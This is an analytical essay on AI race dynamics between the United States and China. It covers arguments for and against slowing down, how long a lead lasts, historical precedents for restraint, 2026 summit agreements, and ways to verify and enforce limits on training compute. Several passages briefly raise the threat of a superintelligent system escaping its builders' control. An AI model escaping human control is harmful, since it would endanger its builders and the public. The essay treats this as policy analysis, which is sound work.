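Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely because of the dangers of AI. According to Rendall and colleagues, he wanted the country to build a large enough lead that it could later give up part of it to do more safety work, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Noahpinion, an economics blog, similarly argues that China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead.

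This is the strongest reason to race for someone who worries about safety, since only a country with a lead can slow down without being overtaken. But the plan works only if the leader then slows down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. Events in 2026 partly support them. Trump treated the American lead as something to protect, although Anthropic gave up some of its own lead by holding back a model.

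*The Manhattan Trap* attacks the case for racing on its own assumptions. The name refers to proposals for an American project to build superintelligence on the model of the one that built the atomic bomb. Supporters of such a project assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, meaning that it could overcome even a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and draw three consequences:

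- China would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack it before completion.
- A system able to defeat the armed forces of a great power would also be a mortal danger to its builder if it escaped control, and a race would leave less time to prevent that.
- The few people in charge of the system would gain power over their own country, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

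The argument is effective against anyone who expects a victory that is both decisive and safe, but less so against someone who wants a lead for ordinary economic and military reasons. Katzke and Futerman treat seeking that kind of lead as a separate policy.

They also give an example in which a self-interested state would race despite the danger. The United States believes that building a system carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would wait if American restraint and some way of checking on China reduced the 20% to below 10%, but not if restraint left China's plans unchanged.

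In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, first through spies and hackers and, if that failed, perhaps by attacking data centres. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It would undermine the case for racing, because a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage. It would also give some protection to a country that slowed down, because that country could threaten to disrupt a rival that didn't.

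Hendrycks and colleagues don't support a voluntary moratorium either. They argue that armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a halt, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They would rather combine deterrence with stronger domestic chip production and measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Deterrence is the weak point, because governments might not carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless computing, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks alone would be enough.

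Winning the race may also bring a smaller advantage than the case for racing requires. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrence even against superintelligence, and others who think spies would soon erode any advantage. Anthropic based a May 2026 policy paper on the assumption that the contest will be decided within about two years, which ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions. If the contest lasts for decades, as competition over earlier general-purpose technologies did, losing six months matters much less.

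### How long a lead lasts

Suppose that the lead is nine months, at the upper end of a plausible range for late 2026, and that the rival keeps its pace. If the leader works at a fraction v of its normal speed for t months, then

remaining lead = 9 − (1 − v) × t months.

If a country with a nine-month lead works at half speed for six months, it makes three months' progress while its rival makes six, so its lead shrinks to six months.

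| Leader's speed | Lead after six months | Time until the rival draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 7.5 months | 36 months |
| Half | 6 months | 18 months |
| One quarter | 4.5 months | 12 months |
| Full stop | 3 months | 9 months |

Each of these choices eventually delays the frontier by the same nine months. At half speed, for example, the leader takes 18 months to make nine months' progress. Slowing down spreads the delay over more than nine months, but a country cannot delay the frontier by more than its lead unless its rival slows down too.

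A short pause would therefore not hand over the lead. If every American lab stopped for six weeks, as Anthropic did with one pretraining run, the United States would still have seven and a half months of its nine-month lead. The six-month pause that the 2023 letter called for would leave three months. A one-year stop would put the rival three months ahead, or six months ahead if the American lead had been only six months at the start.

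### What changes the sum

A country that copies the leader can move quickly while the leader's methods and models show what works, but it slows down once it catches up and has nothing left to copy. Suppose the rival is nine months behind and would move at only 60% of its usual speed without American work to learn from. If the United States stopped for a year, the rival would still catch up after nine months, but in the remaining three it would gain a lead of 1.8 months instead of three. It might also catch up sooner, since following can be easier than leading. Relying on copying therefore makes it easier for a follower to catch up but harder for it to pull ahead. This is consistent with China's lag, which has stayed at several months for years despite its much smaller supply of chips.

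A lab can give rivals less to copy, without slowing its own research, by keeping a new model internal. If it instead stops training but keeps selling its best model, others can keep learning from that model.

When a country has two leading labs, a pause by one hurts that lab much more than it hurts the country. Imagine that one American lab is nine months ahead of China and another is eight months ahead. If the first stops, the second passes it after a month, and the country's lead never falls below eight months. The pressure on a single lab not to slow down therefore comes mainly from other American labs. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* also lists domestic competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles, and an agreement with China would remove neither. A common rule for all American labs would remove the pressure they put on each other, but it would slow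 the whole country and start to shrink its lead.

A short lead matters most if AI speeds up its own development. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into one year. A country that reached that point nine months before its rival would make seven and a half years' progress, measured at the old speed, before the rival began to accelerate. If it stopped just short of that point, the rival could gain the same advantage instead. People who expect this acceleration soon therefore have the strongest reason to fear a badly timed pause.

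They also have the strongest reason to think that a partial slowdown would sacrifice little of the leader's advantage. If the leader worked at five times the old speed instead of ten while its rival stayed at the old speed, its lead would still grow by 24 months of old-speed progress in half a year (6 × 4), compared with 54 at full speed (6 × 9). Amodei argues that slowing from extremely fast to only somewhat fast progress gives up relatively little strategic advantage, The Times of Israel reported. On METR's estimate that Anthropic improves its models 1.9 times as fast as before, the company could slow down by almost half and still match its old pace. However, Chinese labs also use AI to write code, and nobody has published a comparable measurement of their progress.

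### Does restraint ever hold?

Many people who oppose a slowdown doubt that rivals ever hold back from a valuable technology. Biology offers three tests of this.

In July 1974, a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might spread. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975, about 140 scientists and other experts met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that allowed most of the work to resume in suitably protected laboratories.

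Competing scientists in several countries therefore held back without a treaty. But the pause lasted only about seven months, covered a few kinds of experiment and came before there was much of a biotechnology industry. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial ones rarely do. In 1977, for example, a San Francisco team competing to clone the gene for insulin, a potentially lucrative drug, used a piece of carrier DNA before the authorities had certified it as the new rules required.

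In the second case, the United States government acted after accidents at federal laboratories. In October 2014 it paused new funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such work.

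This unilateral pause lasted more than three years, and no rival gained an obvious strategic advantage from it. The competitive stakes were low, though, because the research promised neither large profits nor military dominance. The pause did not bind other countries, and its boundaries were disputed. During those years, researchers in Wuhan built hybrid bat coronaviruses, partly with American money, under a grant that US officials had decided the pause did not cover. A pause on "dangerous" AI training would raise similar disputes about what it covers.

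The Soviet Union provides the best evidence against relying on a rival's promise. President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty that banned them but included no inspections. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet leadership had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid a huge weapons programme and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued despite the treaty.

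Mistrust helped keep the Soviet biological weapons program going. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. In the trust game, such mistrust is enough to make a country race even if it would prefer mutual restraint.

The United States slowed down alone in biological weapons, and the Soviet Union overtook it. That did not win the Soviet Union the Cold War, partly because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. The United States could tolerate being overtaken because biological weapons were not decisive. A secret AI programme on the scale of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, would be much more dangerous if superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, but it would also need enormous data centres, which are harder to disguise than a vaccine factory.

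## Could the United States and China agree to slow down?

As of 5 December 2026, the United States and China had not agreed to slow AI development, and neither government is publicly reported to have proposed it in their talks. They have agreed to report serious AI incidents to each other and to keep people in charge of nuclear and major military decisions. Inspectors could probably check a limit on the largest training runs, because these need tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A limit on how labs use AI in their own research would be much harder to check.

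### What the two governments have agreed

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not cover conventional weapons or AI that warns commanders of an attack, and it included no way to check that either country complied.

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 produced little on AI. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, Trump's remarks suggested that the leaders had hardly discussed AI beyond shared safety standards. China announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date, and the United States had not made a similar announcement by the following week, when the analysis appeared. The leaders also agreed on a Board of Trade, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the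 U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, it seems to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which excludes AI and advanced chips. China therefore can't easily use the board to ask for chips in return for restraint. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and credited the visit with moving the two countries into a more pragmatic dialogue on AI.

The Washington summit on 24 September produced the first concrete steps. The White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of super intelligence, its name for AI, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). CBS News reported that both governments confirmed the channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. China's own summary mentioned continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI, according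 to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. But in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents are serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. It is not publicly known, for example, whether the United States would have to report another case like the break-in at Hugging Face.

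Before the third summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only a more general remark by Xi that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted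 by Rediff (2026)).

Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. This agreement may not change much in practice, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve an attack has little control over the decision, despite being involved in it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies, and warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

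Trump also told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that "we didn't get into the definition", BigGo Finance reported. The guardrails therefore don't yet require either country to do anything.

Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* lists the main themes as energy security, new technologies and cutting regulation. AI could come up under new technologies, but a summit that aims to cut regulation is unlikely to produce an agreement to limit AI.

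### Why neither government has accepted a limit

None of these agreements limits how fast a company may develop AI, how much compute it may use or how capable its models may become. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead in AI, The Straits Times reported. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which he thought would destroy the technology's potential. Bessent also argued that a lead for American labs is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks.

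China's government has not publicly rejected the idea of a limit. On 14 September, its foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the calls for a slowdown but also asked all parties to promote open and inclusive AI development, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. That request is an objection to Amodei's plan, which would keep China behind. At the White House ten days later, Xi said both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as some openness to setting boundaries, in contrast to Trump.

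Xi's openness is easy to overrate, because a promise of human control commits China to little and China has not had to respond to a formal offer. A simple freeze would also leave China in second place, with perhaps a seventh of America's compute. China would therefore probably want something in return, most obviously more chips, but the United States tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chips are the concession American officials are least willing to make, because they think the chips would help China catch up.

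Another obstacle, according to CSIS, is that neither government has a comprehensive domestic policy for managing the conflict between wanting the best commercial models and fearing what such models could do. A common limit is hard to negotiate before either side has decided what limit it would accept for its own companies.

### How inspectors could check a limit

Suppose the two countries agreed not to train any model with more than 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the compute used to train Grok 4. Each would need to verify that the other was complying without learning how to copy its models.

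*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by the American research institute RAND, describes six largely independent layers of checks on work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. Several layers are needed because no single check is reliable. If each had an even chance of catching a violation, and one failing did not make the others more likely to fail, all six would miss it only once in 64 times (2⁶ = 64). RAND warns that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test some of the technology.

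**Declaring data centres.** Each country would first list its large data centres, with their location, power supply and number of chips. A Grok 4-sized run is hard to hide. If an Nvidia H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, finishing the run in a year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) takes

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 40,000 chips.

At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 40,000 chips would draw 56 megawatts, about as much as 45,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the cooling equipment and power lines that such a site needs, and Epoch AI already uses them, along with permits, to estimate the size of large data centres.

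**Tracking chips.** The next step is to check that no chips have gone undeclared. Manufacturers would record the serial number of each new chip, and owners would report every sale. Timing a chip's reply to a coded message from a nearby server could also help prove where the chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means that the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away.

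This works better for future chips than for those already sold. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China have the computing power of 660,000 H100s. In one well-connected cluster, they could repeat Grok 4's training in about 22 days. They are probably scattered over many sites and owners, which makes such a run difficult, but an agreement that left them out would still omit a lot of compute. China's total compute is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's estimate ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100s, so if China declared two million, outsiders could not tell whether the declaration was complete or omitted more than half.

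**Checking training runs.** Inspectors must then find out what the declared chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights during training. The developer would later hand over a record of the run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the run and check that the resulting weights matched the fingerprints. They could do this in a sealed facility that released only a pass or fail result, so that neither side learned the other's methods.

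A cheaper approach is to measure the traffic between chips. In pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates, whereas chips serving customers mostly communicate with a few neighbours. Limiting the connections between small groups of chips would let a company serve customers but make a large training run very slow. This approach works less well for reinforcement learning, because most of the compute goes into letting a model attempt tasks, which looks much like ordinary use, and the weights change less often. A rule written for the pretraining runs of 2023 would miss much of the training that improves models now.

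Inspectors would have to visit the sites to check that the declarations and devices are genuine. They would not need to examine every chip. If a country misused 1% of its declared chips and inspectors tested 300 at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But they could not find undeclared chips this way.

Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that inspections like these can often make up for missing verification technology. Governments that wanted an agreement soon could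 start with more inspectors and later replace some of them with devices.

**Whistleblowers.** A secret programme needs researchers, engineers and electricians, any of whom might report it. An agreement could offer them rewards, legal protection and asylum. Whistleblowing has a mixed record with biological weapons. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme, fled to Britain and described it in detail, but by then it had been running for more than 15 years. AI advances too fast for a delay like that to be acceptable. China's political system would also make reporting more dangerous for a Chinese engineer than for an American one, so the United States would have to worry that whistleblowing was a weaker safeguard in China.

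| Check | What exists | What needs development | How a cheat could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Satellite images, permits, power records | A right to inspect suspicious sites | Many small sites, or chips inside an ordinary factory |
| Chip tracking | Serial numbers, export records, Nvidia's location software | Tamper-proof location checks; a count of older chips | Smuggled or secretly made chips; chips kept offline |
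| Training checks | Company logs; research on repeating parts of a run | Monitoring devices that both sides trust; tests for reinforcement learning | False logs; training disguised as customer use |
| Inspectors | Arms-control experience; outside evaluators at some American labs | Access rules that protect weights and trade secrets | Delayed visits; work moved to another site |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection in some places, such as California | Safe ways to report across borders | Small teams, strict secrecy, threats |

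### Could anyone enforce it?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that the democracies could not make their rivals keep to a halt, because AI is enormously valuable, both economically and militarily, and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that the two sides could verify and enforce a joint slowdown. He conceded that the most useful agreements would probably be much harder to enforce than the easiest arms-control treaties. But he argued that some would be simple, such as one in which each side destroys a large part of its compute. He thought the political will was missing, and he did not expect governments to find it.

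Amodei has since moved some way towards this view. His September plan includes agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as democracies can verify them. The remaining disagreement is about how good verification has to be.

Verification is good enough for the leading country if it reveals cheating well before the lead runs out. Suppose that both countries agree to stop but China secretly continues at full speed. If the United States finds out after four months and resumes at once, a nine-month American lead shrinks to five months. China has less protection, because if the United States cheated for four months, China would be 13 months behind. China therefore has at least as much reason as the United States to insist on inspections.

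This calculation holds only if AI progress stays at roughly its present speed. If AI made research ten times as fast, four months of secret work would produce more than three years of progress at the old rate, which is more than any plausible lead. An agreement is therefore easier to enforce before AI automates most research than afterwards.

Destroying chips is easy to observe, but it makes any hidden chips matter more. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the United States has the equivalent of about 14.4 million H100s and China about two million, including 660,000 smuggled ones. If both destroyed 80% of their chips, China would still have about a seventh of the American total. If China kept its smuggled chips undeclared and destroyed 80% of the rest, it would have about 930,000 against America's 2.9 million, or nearly a third. Both countries would also have to stop buying replacements. Otherwise,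 at the usual 2.5-fold annual growth in new chips' computing power, new chips would reverse an 80% cut in less than two years (ln 5 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 1.8).

Better methods would slowly weaken any limit on compute. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. After three years, a model equal to Grok 4 would need a twenty-seventh of the original compute, and about 1,500 H100s could train it in a year. Inspectors would have far more trouble finding a data centre that small. The parties would have to lower the limit regularly or restrict research on better methods, which is nearly impossible to monitor because much of it needs only small experiments. This supports Greenblatt's position in the short run and Amodei's in the long run. A joint slowdown of a year or two looks enforceable, but a halt lasting decades would need much stricter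 controls on computing and research than anyone has yet designed.

Enforcement also requires a penalty, and the simplest is for the other side to resume development. The United States could also cut off chip exports to China, though it already withholds its best chips, and China could restrict rare earth exports. Neither country can force the other to comply, so each would have to keep preferring the agreement to a race. China would also have to believe that an American promise would outlast the president who made it. A treaty would be more durable than an executive agreement, but it needs the support of two thirds of the Senate.

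### From the easiest agreement to the hardest

The possible agreements run roughly from those that cost the two governments least to those that cost them most.

| Possible agreement | What someone would have to check | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Very little | Agreed in September, with no published definition of an incident |
| Exchange methods for testing models | Very little | Expected by Bessent before Shenzhen; no published result |
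| Keep people in charge of nuclear and major military decisions | Secret military procedures | Nuclear statement in 2024; unwritten wider understanding in 2026 |
| Announce large data centres and training runs | Power use, chip numbers, suspicious sites | No known government proposal |
| Stop the largest pretraining runs together for some months | Activity at the large data centres | No known government proposal |
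| Make labs wait before using new models in AI research | Daily work inside every leading lab | Amodei's proposal for an American law; no known government proposal between the two countries |
| Cap all training at a low level, or destroy chips | Nearly all advanced chips in the world | Proposals by researchers |

The agreements at the top of the table are not necessarily the easiest to verify. The military understanding was politically possible partly because nobody can check it and it requires no visible change. A joint stop to large pretraining runs would be far easier to check but would cost companies billions of dollars in idle or diverted chips. Amodei's waiting period would let both countries keep training, which makes it more acceptable than a stop, but inspectors would have to know which model helped write which code.

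Announcing data centres and training runs would be a useful next step. It wouldn't slow anyone down, so Trump could accept it without giving up his objection to limits. It would also start the register that any later limit needs. That register will take time to build, so if the governments wait for a frightening accident before starting, they will have to either stop without being able to check on each other or carry on. China might still refuse, because an accurate list of its chips would show the United States how well export controls work and where the smuggled hardware is. The United States could help by offering an amnesty for any chips China declared, but it would then have to accept past smuggling.

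MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, is among the strictest proposals. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, one five-hundredth of what Grok 4 used, and monitor those above 10²². Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a registered facility. Because the limit is so low, a violator with a few hundred chips could complete a banned run within months. Inspectors would therefore have to account for many chips, and the treaty would affect universities and ordinary companies as well as frontier labs.

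### Who else would have to join

An agreement between the United States and China might be enough for a pause of a few months. The two countries are home to nearly all the leading developers, and no other country could reach the frontier in that time. A longer agreement would also need Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, the main suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines. These governments could stop new chips from reaching a country outside the agreement, at least until that country had its own chip industry.

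The agreement would next have to include countries that host data centres, because a lab barred from training in California or Shanghai could otherwise rent chips in India, Malaysia or the Gulf. India matters more as a host than as a competitor, but a long halt could change that. India's public pool of GPUs would currently take about 320 days to match Grok 4. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, that would drop to about 107 days after a year. India would still be far behind the frontier if others had kept going, but not if they had stopped.

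India might resist joining. It has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because it lets only five countries keep nuclear weapons. India could object to an AI agreement that preserved the American and Chinese lead for the same reason. MIRI's limit would probably also rule out the trillion-parameter model that Sarvam AI is preparing. A higher limit would leave Indian developers unaffected for now. Guaranteed access to chips and foreign models could also make membership worthwhile, since India has so far cared more about using AI than about building the strongest model.

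Limiting future training would not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded. China's government could bind most of the best developers of these models, which are Chinese, and the European Union would have to bind Mistral. But anyone can improve a downloaded model with further reinforcement learning, using much less compute than its original training took, and inspectors looking for huge training runs would not notice. The agreement would therefore have to stop developers from publishing the weights of models near the limit before it took effect. That would be awkward for China, because Xi has presented the country as a pioneer of open-source AI, as the Associated Press reported, and its labs have won many of their foreign users by giving their models away.
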